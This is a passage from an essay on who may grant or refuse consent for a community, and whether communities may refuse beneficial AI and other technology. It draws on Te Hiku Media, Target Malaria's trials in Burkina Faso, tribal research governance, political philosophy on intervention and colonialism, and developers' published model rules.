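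Many Māori speakers may prefer a free product that already runs on their phones. Te Hiku's licence doesn't stop them from using one, as a ban would, so they can choose between Te Hiku's tools and ChatGPT. But withholding the recordings disadvantages those who choose ChatGPT, because it will probably recognise their speech less well than it could. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of speakers how they weigh this trade-off. The 2,500 people who joined the campaign were volunteers, and they chose Te Hiku when it had no serious rival.

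Guarding its recordings did not keep Māori out of foreign models, if that was Te Hiku's aim. Companies took the language from the web anyway, and their chatbots now write it fluently. But scraping the web did not give them the recordings that Te Hiku kept to itself. Te Hiku's approach also gave the northern tribes a team that could stop a release, which scraping would not have done. If a general model someday transcribes northern Māori better than Te Hiku's does, the station will have to decide whether to adopt it, and it will have the test recordings and linguists to check the model's transcriptions.

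## Who can grant or refuse consent for a community

Te Hiku Media answers to five tribes, so a northern Māori speaker who dislikes one of its decisions knows where to complain. Many communities have several bodies that could claim to speak for them, or none. The lack of one clear representative matters most when people cannot opt out individually. One of the best-documented cases comes from outside AI. On 1 July 2019 researchers released about 6,400 genetically modified male mosquitoes in Bana, a village of some 1,000 people in western Burkina Faso, and a villager who objected had no way to keep them out of her yard.

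The researchers belonged to Target Malaria, a consortium led by Imperial College London and funded mainly by the Gates Foundation. Its local partner was IRSS, a Burkinabè health research institute. The consortium hopes eventually to use a gene drive, a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an insect's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. The mosquitoes at Bana were sterile and had no gene drive. The team only wanted to learn how long they survived and how far they flew, so the villagers could expect no protection from malaria.

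### How Bana gave its agreement

The World Health Organization considers individual consent unsuitable for releases of genetically modified mosquitoes and calls for "community authorisation" instead. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) points out that this term has no agreed definition. Target Malaria therefore worked out its own procedure. Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, who ran the project's work with the village, describe it in *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (2021).

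The team first held 35 interviews and 15 group discussions to learn how Bana made decisions, and drew up a list of people who could speak for it. They checked the list with women, young people and the Mossi and Fulani minorities, who settled there after the Bobo founded the village, and then put it to a meeting of the whole village. In 2018 four representatives signed an agreement: the chief, a councillor and two members of the village development council. A household could still refuse mosquito collection by researchers inside its home, but not the release.

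Four months before the release, the team surveyed the village's 130 households. Of 148 people who gave an opinion, 143 agreed with the research. Only 56 to 60 per cent (the paper's figures are inconsistent) could describe how the release would work. Many villagers supported something they could not explain, though the same is true of most patients who agree to an operation. A bigger weakness is that the interviewers worked for the team seeking permission. They also spoke mainly to heads of household, who in Bana are the oldest members of their families.

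### What critics found there

In October 2018, after the representatives had signed, the journalist Zahra Moloo travelled to the area with a campaigner against the project and a member of a farmers' organisation. Villagers turned them away from Bana, and young men in Souroukoudingan, another village in the project, threatened to burn their car. On a later visit, Moloo interviewed farmers living away from the centre of Bana. In *Burkina Faso's Mosquito Controversy*, Moloo (2018) reports that none of the people she spoke to had seen a consent form. One farmer told her, "If I am not able to understand, I cannot give my consent".

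Moloo also reports that the village chief and the customary chief believed the release would reduce malaria. If so, at least one of the four signatories had misunderstood the most important fact about it. This is hard to reconcile with a 2017 internal audit that found good understanding across the village. The survey is easier to reconcile with her report, because it came five months after her visit and outlying farmers may have known less than the average household.

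Village leaders later gave a more favourable account. Peltier's *Russia's Latest Target in Africa* reports that elders told *New York Times* reporters they had read and signed a contract, and that the imam said the researchers had explained their goals clearly. But the critics' complaint was mostly about the other villagers.

Other critics thought the project should not have gone ahead even with the village's agreement. In the African Centre for Biodiversity's statement *Civil Society Denounces the Release of GM mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (2019), 41 organisations objected that the villagers bore a risk without any benefit, since a few biting females might escape with the males. The risk was probably small, but a trial that offers participants nothing needs their agreement more than one that might help them.

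People outside Bana also wanted a say. An activist in Bobo-Dioulasso, a city 18 kilometres away, told Moloo that nobody could confine mosquitoes to one village. Beisel and Ganle (2019), in *The Release of Genetically Engineered Mosquitoes in Burkina Faso*, ask where "local" would end. Mosquitoes usually fly only a few kilometres, but the wind or a truck can carry them much further. This hardly matters for sterile males, which leave no descendants, but a gene drive could eventually reach people in several countries.

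The two sides also disagreed about which standard applied. ETC Group (2018), which campaigns against gene drives, said the project fell short of the consent requirement just adopted under the UN biodiversity convention. Thizy and colleagues report that experts at a workshop co-organised by Target Malaria preferred "community agreement" to free, prior and informed consent, partly because the project did not work in areas with recognised indigenous peoples. The draft UN text that Beisel and Ganle quote weakens that reason, because it covers "indigenous peoples and local communities", and Bana is a local community.

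### How the government ended the project

By July 2025 the project had permission for a different kind of release. Target Malaria (2025) lists approvals from the national biosafety agency, the environmental agency, a health research ethics committee and the villages concerned. On 11 August the team released about 16,000 male mosquitoes at Souroukoudingan, modified so that nearly all their offspring would be male. Kupferschmidt (2025) reports in *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria* that a week later police raided IRSS and sealed its laboratories. On 22 August the research ministry ended the project, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide.

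The ministry that ended the project also supervised the biosafety agency that had approved the release six weeks earlier, so the state had given two opposite answers. The government's statement did not make its reasons clear, according to Adegoke's *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub* (2025), though the abstract of Kupferschmidt's article says the government cited a lack of public support. Nobody seems to have measured that support. Pro-Russian influencers had spread a false claim that the mosquitoes caused dengue fever, which a different species carries. But Burkinabè farming and food groups had opposed the project for years on other grounds, and their coalition, CVAB (2025), welcomed the decision as a defence of the country's scientific and health sovereignty.

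The ministry's decision prevailed. Target Malaria had promised not to act without the villages' agreement, so Bana could presumably have kept the mosquitoes out by refusing, but its agreement could not oblige the state to allow them. Target Malaria said that it respected the government's sovereignty.

A national government has a reasonable claim to decide about insects that cross village boundaries. This government's claim was weaker than most because it took power in a military coup in 2022. An elected government would have been better placed to say what the public wanted, but it too could have overruled a village of 1,000 people without asking them.

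### Seven bodies that might decide

The table compares bodies that could answer for a community.

| Body | Why its answer might count | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| The state | It has legal authority and, in a democracy, voters chose it | It sacrifices a small group to the majority or to the rulers' own interests |
| An elected tribal government | Members chose it under their own laws | Its powers may stop at the edge of tribal land |
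| Customary leaders | Tradition supports them and people accept them | They favour older men or the founding families |
| A court | The constitution gives it power over the other bodies | It hears only the cases that people bring, and can block a project but not consent to one |
| An NGO or data trust | It has expertise, or people have entrusted something to it | It answers to donors or trustees rather than to the community |
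| A citizens' assembly | Its members resemble the population and have time to study the question | The organisers choose the question and the experts, and can ignore the answer |
| A vote of all adults | Everyone has an equal say | A majority accepts a risk that mostly falls on a minority |

Burkina Faso's government and Bana's chief are examples of a state and a customary leader. The Navajo Nation's moratorium on genetic research is one of the best-known policies of an elected tribal government. *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members, notes that cultural leaders were deeply involved in the discussions that led to the moratorium. Two associations of traditional healers speak on Navajo customs, and the people surveyed wanted more consultation with such leaders and with the Nation's local chapters. Consulting healers about blood and chapters about local concerns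 makes it harder to dismiss an elected council as unrepresentative.

Courts mostly protect other people's right to decide. Kenya's High Court, for example, suspended the transfer of health data to the United States without refusing consent on patients' behalf, and it could not have given consent for them either.

NGOs often speak for communities that never chose them. None of the 41 organisations that denounced the mosquito release held any office in Bana, though some were networks of African farmers and may have understood village life better than Imperial College did. A data trust, whose board holds data for other people and decides who may use them, has a firmer basis for its decisions. Te Hiku does something similar for the people who contributed recordings, but it has no such mandate from other Māori speakers.

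In January 2006 a citizens' jury of about 45 farmers met in Sikasso, in neighbouring Mali, to consider genetically modified crops. They questioned scientists and other witnesses for several days and then rejected the crops. The jury had no legal power, but it gave ordinary farmers time to question both sides, which most people in Bobo-Dioulasso did not have in 2019.

Even a vote of all adults can lack legal force. In June 2005, most of the communities in Sipacapa, a Maya municipality in Guatemala, voted against a gold mine, but the country's Constitutional Court later held that the result was not binding. Votes also work best on simple questions. Villagers could vote on whether to allow a release, but could hardly vote on how many variables a predictive model should contain.

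### Matching protections to how organised a community is

No single body suits every community. *Protecting Communities in Biomedical Research* (2000), by the bioethicists Charles Weijer and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposes a way to choose. It lists features that a community may have, such as a common culture, a territory, a way for members to communicate, representatives, and a legitimate political authority. It also lists protections that researchers might provide, which are consulting the community while designing a study, asking for its consent, involving it in the work, negotiating later uses of samples, and showing it the results before publication. A protection applies only where the community has the features that make it workable.

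The most important distinction is between consent and consultation. A tribe or a town has a legitimate political authority, so researchers should ask that authority for consent as well as asking individuals. People with HIV have no such authority, but organisations represent many of them, and researchers can consult those organisations without treating their answer as binding. Some groups, such as people with blood type O, have neither, so there may be nobody to ask on the group's behalf.

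This explains why it would be reasonable to ask the Havasupai for consent but odd to ask "African women" for it. It also fits Bana fairly well, since the village had a territory, recognised leaders and regular meetings.

The scheme gives the least organised people the least protection, although they may need it most. The children in the child-welfare database that Eticas audited are an example. Weijer and Emanuel could fairly reply that inventing a spokesman for these children would not protect them. They need rights that do not depend on being organised, such as notice, an appeal and an independent audit.

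### Juengst's case against group gatekeepers

Eric Juengst, another American bioethicist, doubted that groups should act as gatekeepers at all. In *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998), he argued that the populations geneticists study rarely coincide with a group that can make decisions. Populations are also nested, with families inside villages, villages inside tribes, and tribes inside larger populations that share much of their ancestry. Whichever level researchers ask for consent, their findings will also bear on people at other levels.

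The Havasupai and the neighbouring Hualapai are closely related peoples with separate governments. If the Hualapai agreed to a study of inherited disease and the Havasupai refused, the results would still suggest a good deal about the Havasupai, even though they had given no blood. If researchers instead needed permission from every related people, one council could stop all the others from taking part in research they wanted.

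Juengst also saw a moral danger in asking a tribe or an ethnic group for permission to study "its" genes. Doing so suggests that social groups are biological units, a belief that underlies much of the stigma the permission is supposed to prevent. A group's approval may also make people feel protected when they are not.

One reply is that a tribe's authority comes from its government, not from its members' genes. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention*, which describes a research training programme in Arizona, explains that a tribal government may approve or reject every part of a study, including the use of data without names. Similarly, Dutch research reveals a lot about Belgians, but nobody thinks this makes it pointless for Belgium to regulate laboratories on its own soil. This is a good answer for peoples with a government and a membership roll, but it is of little use to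 those without them.

Asking for different things at different distances also partly solves the nesting problem. Experts at a workshop described by Thizy and colleagues suggested full agreement from villages where researchers release mosquitoes, a looser arrangement through local authorities in the surrounding area where they only monitor them, and information for the wider public. They also thought communities should help draw their own boundaries, which seems important because a developer that draws them alone can leave out whoever is likely to object.

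Juengst's objection is still strong where effects spread without limit. No existing body could consent for everyone a successful gene drive might reach. The closest thing would be an agreement between the affected states, several of which may be no more representative than Burkina Faso's government.

### Members who disagree

In Bana's survey, 5 of the 148 people did not agree with the research, but the mosquito release went ahead. Requiring unanimity would have let any one of the five block it. That would be unreasonable for a small trial with short-lived insects, but more reasonable if the five had faced a serious risk of injury. *Procedural Legitimacy* (Sykes, Bigirwenkya and colleagues, 2024) describes how Target Malaria developed a later model of agreement, and lists among its challenges reaching a common decision when some people consent and others dissent.

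A community can often reduce the conflict by separating the parts of a project that people can opt out of from the parts they can't. Bana did this when it let each household decide whether to allow mosquito collection in its home. A majority should also be unable to override some protections. For example, a village meeting could not properly vote to let a company publish one woman's medical record.

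The disagreement may also be between people who hold power in the community and people who don't. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that giving rights to a cultural group can strengthen the men who control it. Men exercise much of that control at home, where outsiders do not see it. She wanted women to be fully represented in any negotiation over group rights, especially young women, because older women often have a stake in the existing order.

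Critics thought that Okin underestimated the women she wanted to protect. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri replied that Okin judged other women's religions from the outside instead of listening to what those women said about them. The same criticism would fairly apply to a developer who dismissed a council of elders because it offends Western taste. But it also supports Okin's practical demand, since finding out what young women think requires asking them.

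Target Malaria's auditors interviewed women, young people and members of ethnic minorities in Bana, who said they accepted the representatives. But a regional women's group with several thousand members told Moloo that it had first heard of the project at a workshop in July 2018, and that everyone there rejected the mosquitoes. The project had introduced the auditors to the people they interviewed, and campaigners critical of the project had organised the workshop, so neither setting was ideal for finding out what women thought.

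A secret ballot that counts men and women separately would be more informative. In a hypothetical village, 400 men and 400 women vote on a chatbot for pregnant patients. The men favour it by 300 to 100, and the women oppose it by 250 to 150. The chatbot wins by 450 to 350, but the women's result should decide whether the clinic adopts it, because they are the ones who might use it. If the vote were on a flood prediction system, the same result would be a reason to find out what worried the women, but it is not obvious that either sex should overrule the other.

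### Members who live elsewhere

About 71 per cent of American tribal citizens live outside tribal lands, many in cities. American policy moved people to cities in the twentieth century, partly to weaken tribes' claims to land. According to *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data*, tribal councils and their review boards regulate research on tribal land but not necessarily beyond it. A university hospital in Seattle can therefore collect DNA from a tribe's members without asking the tribe, and some large projects recruit in cities this way.

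*A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Beans, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an online workshop held in March and April 2021. The 36 participants kept returning to solidarity, the idea that members of a people owe each other care wherever they live. On this view, a tribe's duty to protect its citizens extends beyond the reservation. Several participants thought standard consent forms were inadequate because they cover only the individual.

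The participants offered several remedies:

- A tribal council could take an official position on a study and send it to members in the city, who would then decide for themselves.
- Researchers could consult organisations that serve urban Native Americans. The Indian Health Service already has a policy for this, called urban confer.
- A data trust could oversee the use of samples from people of many tribes.
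- A university could list the tribes with which it has agreements, and require a plan for working with any other tribe before research starts.

The council's advice is probably the best of these for an individual's own decision. It gives a woman in Seattle information she would otherwise lack, and she can still join a study of an illness she has. But if the tribe can only advise, a few members in the city can expose everyone else to the kind of harm the Havasupai suffered. One way to divide the decision is to let her choose whether to give a sample, but require the tribe's permission before researchers publish anything that names the tribe. Her DNA could then be used in a study of 100,000 Americans without being used as evidence about her tribe.

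Experts invited by a research consortium made the workshop's suggestions without putting them to a vote of urban members. Some of those members may feel closer to their neighbours than to a council hundreds of kilometres away, and others may belong to a tribe that the United States does not recognise.

### Rival leaders, and places without any

A people may have two governments that disagree. In northern British Columbia, most of the elected councils of the Wet'suwet'en signed agreements with the gas pipeline company Coastal GasLink, while hereditary chiefs opposed the pipeline. The councils' powers come mainly from Canadian law and mostly concern reserves. The chiefs claim an older authority over the much larger territory that the pipeline crosses. Police broke up blockades in 2019 and 2020, and the company finished the pipeline.

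Outsiders should not settle such a dispute by dealing with whichever side says yes. At Sarayaku, residents accused the oil company CGC's team of going further and setting up a rival group to reach an agreement. A developer can avoid much of this by asking which body decides a given kind of question before learning how each would answer. If the leaders cannot agree on that, the developer should usually wait. Waiting lets any faction block a project by starting a quarrel, so the community might set a deadline, after which all adults vote.

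Poor urban districts often have the opposite problem. Residents of an informal settlement may come from many places, rent from absent landlords and have no recognised council. Under Weijer and Emanuel's scheme, they could easily be neither consulted nor asked for consent. But residents can organise. When Nairobi's county government began planning improvements to Mukuru, a very large settlement, in 2017, a residents' federation called Muungano wa Wanavijiji grouped households into cells of about ten. Each cell chose a representative, and the cells then joined into larger units that could take part in the planning.

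This took a lot of work, and a company testing a chatbot would be unlikely to pay for it. It also cannot remove conflicts of interest, since a landlord may welcome an improvement that raises rents. But it shows that outsiders should still ask for consent when a community has no council. For a smaller project, a panel of residents chosen by lottery, with tenants represented in proportion to their numbers, would be much cheaper.

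Future generations cannot organise. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review what public bodies do and advise them but cannot veto their decisions. Some such representation seems sensible, though nobody can check whether the commissioner is right about what unborn people will want. Refusing is also not always the safest answer, because children born in Bana in 2040 will have to live with malaria if nobody finds a way to stop it. People alive now can at least prefer choices that their descendants can reverse. The sterile mosquitoes met that test, as does a data licence that expires after five years, but a working gene drive or a model that anyone can download would not.

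### Three AI systems in one town

Who can grant or refuse consent also depends on the AI system. For example, an Indigenous town of 2,000 people might have an elected council, in a country with an elected parliament. Another 500 members of the community might live in the capital, and one clan might have looked after a set of sacred songs for generations.

If a company offers a free health chatbot that people can use on their own phones, each user, including those in the capital, should decide for herself whether to use it. Her choice affects others very little, so the council has no good reason to stop her, even if most of the town dislikes the idea. The company would need the council's permission for anything that does affect others, such as publishing figures on disease in the town. The decision to replace the clinic's only nurse with the chatbot, however, belongs to the town.

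The government next wants to score every household in the country and pay the poorest 30 per cent. Individual consent cannot work here, because consent is hardly free if refusing a score means losing the chance of payment, and if households can be paid without a score, everyone has a reason to refuse. Parliament raises the money and answers to everyone affected, so it has to authorise the scheme. But the town's 2,000 people are a tiny minority of voters, and a formula that suits the rest of the country may misjudge families who fish, share food and own land in common. The government should seek the council's consent before using the score in the town, and change the formula or find another method if the council refuses. A poor district in the capital may have no council, so its residents should at least get a panel that can test the formula on households they know. Neither the council nor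 the panel could waive a family's right to see its score and appeal against it.

Finally, a developer wants to train a music model on the sacred songs. Parliament's permission would count for little, since the songs are not the country's to give. A vote of the town would not be enough either. If 1,900 people voted in favour and the clan refused, the refusal should stand, because the town had entrusted the songs to the clan. If the clan agreed, the council should still have to agree as well, since the songs matter to the whole people. So should any living singer whose voice is on the recordings. Giving several parties a veto would be a bad way to run a welfare system, but it does little harm here, because nobody goes hungry if the developer has to use other music. The vetoes should cover only the songs, not everyday speech in the same language.

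## Whether a community may refuse help that would work

A community that refuses medical help may lose lives, whereas a clan that keeps its songs from an AI developer endangers nobody's health. In August 2003 the Nigerian state of Kano suspended polio vaccination because some Muslim leaders said the vaccine would make girls infertile. They were wrong, though people in Kano had reason to distrust foreign medicine. In 1996 the American company Pfizer had tested an antibiotic on children there during a meningitis epidemic, and families said nobody had told them it was an experiment. Kano resumed vaccination after about eleven months, with vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. Nigeria's polio cases more than doubled between 2003 and 2004, and the virus spread to countries that had been free of it.

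Kano's leaders were mistaken about the facts. It is harder to judge a community that accepts that a system is accurate and free and would save lives, but still refuses it. Few of the systems discussed so far clearly fit that description. The cash in Togo helped people, but the algorithm only chose who received it. The randomised trial in Kenya found no clear benefit to patients. But AI is improving quickly, so a community may well face this choice soon.

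### Doing a people's work for it

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a free country should generally not help another people overthrow its own rulers. He thought people learn to value and defend free institutions by struggling for them, so freedom that outsiders hand over will not last. He made an exception for a people fighting a foreign ruler, because such a ruler may be too strong for even the most determined rebels.

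This is a prediction about which benefits last, and it fits some AI projects better than others. If a free diagnostic model leads a ministry to stop training nurses, and the donor later withdraws the model, patients could end up worse off than if the ministry had slowly built up its own service. The prediction fits less well for help like a vaccine, which protects a child whether or not her parents struggled to get it.

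Mill is also an awkward ally for Indigenous Peoples. He had worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and he wrote that "barbarians have no rights as a nation", except the right to treatment that would prepare them to become one. His contemporary Richard Cobden stated a simpler rule in *Nonintervention*, that no state may interfere by force in another's domestic concerns without its consent, "even to confer a benefit on it".

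In *The Moral Standing of States* (1980), the American philosopher Michael Walzer gives a reason that does not depend on outcomes. He imagines an Algeria under a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats who respect civil liberties and treat women as equals. They would feel no sense of loss. Walzer thinks this result would be far better, but he is certain that Sweden should not use the chemical.

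Critics accused Walzer of caring more about states than about people. He replied that a community's claim to be left alone comes from its members' individual rights to live in it and to work out its institutions together. Foreigners know too little about its history and loyalties to judge whether its government represents it, so they should normally presume that it does. His example is Nicaragua, where the Sandinista rebels lost a first campaign in 1978 and won in 1979. In between, they had to negotiate with other groups and make commitments about the kind of government they would create. A foreign army that rescued them in 1978 would have cut that bargaining short.

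Walzer was writing about military intervention. He allows it against massacre, enslavement and mass expulsion, and he does not rule out all diplomatic or economic pressure. A free screening service is very different from an invasion. It also differs from the chemical in his thought experiment, because a patient can still object to the service after receiving a diagnosis. Walzer's argument therefore gives a community a much stronger case against outsiders who impose a system than against those who offer one to people who want it.

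### Good government by outsiders

Suppose Sweden peacefully took over Canada without asking and governed it justly. Canadians would keep their civil liberties and public services, and could vote in the enlarged state. Many people would still feel that Sweden had wronged the Canadians, but it is surprisingly hard to say how.

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), the political theorist Lea Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. This wrong is separate from the killing and theft, so even benign colonialism is wrong. She compares it to the case of a woman whose parents force her to marry a domineering man who drinks, then regret it and force her to marry a richer and more sophisticated one. The second husband is better, but she has had no say in either marriage.

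Ypi holds that a new political association needs the consent of the people to whom it is offered. She adds that a people can act wrongly by refusing a fair offer, and that outsiders may press it to reconsider but may not force it to accept. A council can therefore be wrong to refuse a system even though no one else has the right to impose it. Ypi leaves open whether the gains from imposing something could sometimes outweigh the wrong of doing so.

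Laura Valentini, who devised the example of Sweden and Canada, doubts that this distinctive wrong exists. In *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015), she asks who is supposed to be wronged. If it is every individual who did not consent, then ordinary democracies wrong their citizens too, since hardly anyone has consented to being governed. If it is the group itself, then taking over a tyranny wrongs the tyrannical state even when its subjects would welcome the change. Valentini thinks groups matter morally only because they serve their members' legitimate interests.

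She accepts that taking over a reasonably just community might still be wrong. People may have an interest in living under institutions they regard as their own, or in having outsiders respect their accepted procedures, much as a visitor to Britain should respect a queue. But an unjust community would lack this protection, and she thinks many colonised communities, like their colonisers, were probably unjust.

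If this reasoning extends to AI, a council's refusal carries weight only if the council treats its members fairly. The danger is that whoever wants to override the council will also judge whether it is fair. Colonial governments could usually find faults in the peoples they wanted to rule. Valentini partly answers this by suggesting that a blanket rule against takeovers may be the better policy, because real takeovers are usually violent and predatory. Such a rule would give Ypi much of what she wants in practice.

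Neither philosopher's argument covers every foreign app. Ypi defines colonialism as a relation between political collectives, so a charity that offers a village a chatbot does not colonise it in her sense. A national government that scores an Indigenous people under rules those people had no part in making comes much closer to doing so.

### Gifts that take over decisions

The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings deals more directly with charities. In a 2022 Examining Ethics interview about her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices*, she describes two harms a donation can do even while it improves people's lives.

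One is paternalism, which Saunders-Hastings defines as trying to influence, coerce or manipulate someone for her own good in a way that treats her judgement as inferior. This doesn't require force. A donor who gives a poor man $10 worth of soap, for fear that he might waste $10 in cash, is being paternalistic even though the man can refuse it. But Saunders-Hastings says that donating vaccines to a country with poor access to them need not be paternalistic, because cash might not buy them there. The same could be true of a diagnostic model in a district without a specialist.

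The other harm is that donors gain control of decisions that citizens should make together. The Gates Foundation once offered to help American states apply for federal education grants if they could show that they shared its priorities for school reform. Voters had not given rich donors this influence over public schools, though Saunders-Hastings does not suggest that anyone was corrupt. She worries that people in poorer countries will come to look to foreign donors for basic services, so that their own governments never become accountable for providing them.

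She would treat these harms differently. Donors should respect people's personal choices when a gift affects them, but if it affects something people share, such as a school system, the people affected should control it. This suggests a community has a much better claim to refuse a model that reorganises its clinic than one a woman uses on her own phone.

In a review titled *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, Sarah Reckhow finds it hard to see a practical way forward in the book, because reducing paternalism seems to rely on donors restraining themselves and recipients turning down money. It is hard for a sick person to refuse treatment because of its effect on democracy. A council can refuse more easily, but the sick person may then go without treatment because of the council's principles.

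### The people who would have been saved

The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who can save a drowning child with little sacrifice has a duty to do so. That duty is owed to the child, and it would not disappear if a village elder said to leave her in the water. A woman has a similar claim if a foreign AI model could detect her cancer. Self-determination is supposed to benefit the members of a people, so it would be strange if membership weakened her claim to rescue.

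Adults may refuse help for themselves, as defenders of refusal can point out, but a council that refuses for everyone is deciding for other people. Courts in Britain and the United States generally allow a Jehovah's Witness to refuse a blood transfusion for herself, but will order one for her young child over her objection. A council that blocks treatment its members want claims more authority over adults than those courts give a mother over her child.

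The people who refuse help are also often not the ones who suffer. In Kano, children caught polio, and if Zimbabwe's health services collapse after its break with the United States, patients will suffer more than ministers. Defenders of refusal can fairly reply that every government makes such decisions. A parliament that spends money on schools instead of hospitals also lets some people die, but few people think foreigners should therefore set its budget. This reply is convincing when the people at risk had a say and the leaders share the risk, but less so when the leaders can fly abroad for treatment. Robert Mugabe, Zimbabwe's former president, did so before he died in a Singapore hospital in 2019.

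Some leaders gain from refusing help. A councillor might own the pharmacy that a free service would undercut, or fear that better records would show where the clinic's money went. On Valentini's account, a refusal that serves only such interests deserves no respect. Táíwò's complaint about denying people's agency also applies, because outsiders who treat every council's refusal as what its people really want ignore the members who disagree.

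But leaders can profit from agreeing too. The oil company at Sarayaku offered benefits to residents who would support it, and an AI company could do the same. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to examine a decision whichever way it went. The community could require councillors to declare their interests and let members overturn the decision by vote. A leader's conflict of interest does not entitle the company to decide instead, because the company also has an interest in the outcome.

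### Twenty deaths a year

Whether a community may refuse help that would work depends heavily on the kind of system, as an invented example shows. An Indigenous people has 50,000 adults and an elected council. A foreign university offers it a free screening model that would prevent 20 deaths a year if it covered every adult. Of these adults, 35,000 want the model and 15,000 do not, but the council refuses it.

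Suppose first that the model detects skin cancer from photographs people take with their own phones, and that nobody has to use it. If everyone who wants it uses it, and they are at the same risk as the rest, it will prevent 14 deaths a year. Six people a year will still die after declining a service they could have used.

If the council's refusal kept the service out, those 14 lives would be lost every year, while the 15,000 who do not want the service would gain almost nothing. The council should not block it, and the university may reasonably offer it to people directly. Neither Walzer's argument nor Ypi's gives much reason to object, since the university does not govern anyone.

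The council still has a say over resources that people share. If the model raised 2,000 false alarms a year and the community had only one skin specialist, everyone would wait longer to see her, including those who never wanted the model. The council could then refuse to let its clinic take part until the university paid for a second specialist.

Suppose instead that the disease is tuberculosis, which spreads through the air. The model uses phone locations and clinic records to work out who has spent time near an infectious person, so that nurses can test them early. It would prevent 20 deaths a year, but only if it tracked everybody. The council's refusal now protects 15,000 people from surveillance that they do not want and could not avoid by deleting an app.

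The university could still offer a voluntary version. The model would have data on a contact between two people only if both took part. If willing and unwilling people mix at random, it would cover 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of contacts. If the number of deaths prevented falls in proportion, the voluntary version would prevent about 10 a year. (It would do somewhat better if willing people mostly spent time with each other.) Tracking people against their will would therefore have to be justified by the 10 or so additional lives it would save each year, not by all 20.

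They might justify it. Some of the 10 would be people who wanted the system and caught the disease from someone who did not. Mill, in *On Liberty*, also published in 1859, allowed compulsion to prevent harm to others, though not for a person's own good. But the university is the wrong body to compel anyone. The 35,000 can argue with their council, demand a vote or elect a new council, and the university can publish its evidence and keep its offer open.

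The council should not block the voluntary version, for the same reason that it should not block the cancer service. If the voluntary version ran while its members argued about the compulsory one, and the next election were two years away, about 20 people would die because of the delay. Anyone who defends self-determination here has to accept those deaths. That loss seems just about acceptable to members of a people who can change the decision themselves, and much less so if the council never holds elections. If the disease were killing 2,000 people a year, waiting two years would be indefensible, and a national government could reasonably step in for a limited time, with a court able to stop it. There is no obvious death toll between these two cases at which the answer changes.

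### When nobody asks the community

General-purpose chatbots often reach people without any such offer. A woman who wants to know whether a lump is dangerous can ask one on her phone, and her council will never hear of it. Her case resembles that of the cancer service, so the council has no good reason to stop her. Bypassing the community can even help people. A girl in Salta could have asked a chatbot about contraception without the head of her household knowing, and some of the Togolese villagers who hid their hunger from their neighbours might have welcomed private advice.

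Many sensible private choices can add up to a result that nobody chose. For example, a district might have 300 farmers and one agricultural adviser, whose job the ministry will fund as long as at least 200 farmers consult her each year. A chatbot answers most questions faster, so 120 farmers stop visiting her. That leaves 180, and the ministry closes the post, although no farmer voted for that. Those 180 lose an adviser they preferred, and the other 120 can no longer call her when a crop fails for a reason the chatbot cannot identify.

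Languages can decline in a similar way. Parents may ask a chatbot questions in Spanish because its answers are better than those in their own language, and their children then hear a little less of that language each day. The study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan found a similar pressure from recommended videos. Chatbots could also help sustain a language, since one that writes good Māori lets learners practise at any hour.

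Local institutions may also lose their purpose. If families ask a chatbot how to settle arguments over land, elders will hear fewer cases and may become worse at judging them. Whether this is a loss depends on how fair the elders are. A widow whose village has always given a dead man's land to his brothers may be better off with advice from elsewhere.

Walzer's chemical is more like these changes than like a screening test, because in both cases something from outside alters how a whole people thinks, possibly without anyone feeling a loss. But the Algerians in his example had no choice, while a chatbot's users can argue with it or stop using it. Books, radio and missionaries have changed cultures too, and few people think a council should be able to ban foreign novels. Unlike these earlier influences, a few models answer questions from so many people that any bias they share could push many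 communities in the same direction.

Some communities refuse useful technology. Among the Amish, a Christian group in North America, each church district decides which devices its members may use and usually reviews its rules twice a year. The district needs no agreement from a phone company because its rules bind only its members, who join as adults. But family and friends may shun a member who breaks the rules, and children grow up under rules they have not yet accepted.

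A state can act against the company instead. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. Most small peoples have neither that power nor the discipline of the Amish. They can probably do more by protecting the things they share, for example by paying the agricultural adviser even when fewer farmers visit her, or by running schools in their own language. Saunders-Hastings's distinction supports this approach, which leaves decisions about a phone to its owner and decisions about the school to the community.

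### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version) addresses the worry about gradual change quite directly. It says that Claude, the company's model, should help people on their own terms and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude should also be wary of flattening the world's diversity, and should honour existing institutions and ways of life. Anthropic recognises that a model which talks to so many people could influence society far more than one person with the same opinions.

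OpenAI puts more weight on who may give the model instructions. The October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) treats human safety and human rights as paramount, and rules out using models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue independently. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This offers some protection against a model acting on its own judgment of what is best for a people.

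Neither set of rules gives a community the power to refuse on its members' behalf. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, from the businesses and others that build products on it, and from users. OpenAI's models take instructions from much the same parties. A council can become one of these parties by building its own product on either company's model. It could then tell the model not to discuss certain ceremonies, but the instruction would apply only in that product, and members could still ask the ordinary chatbot.

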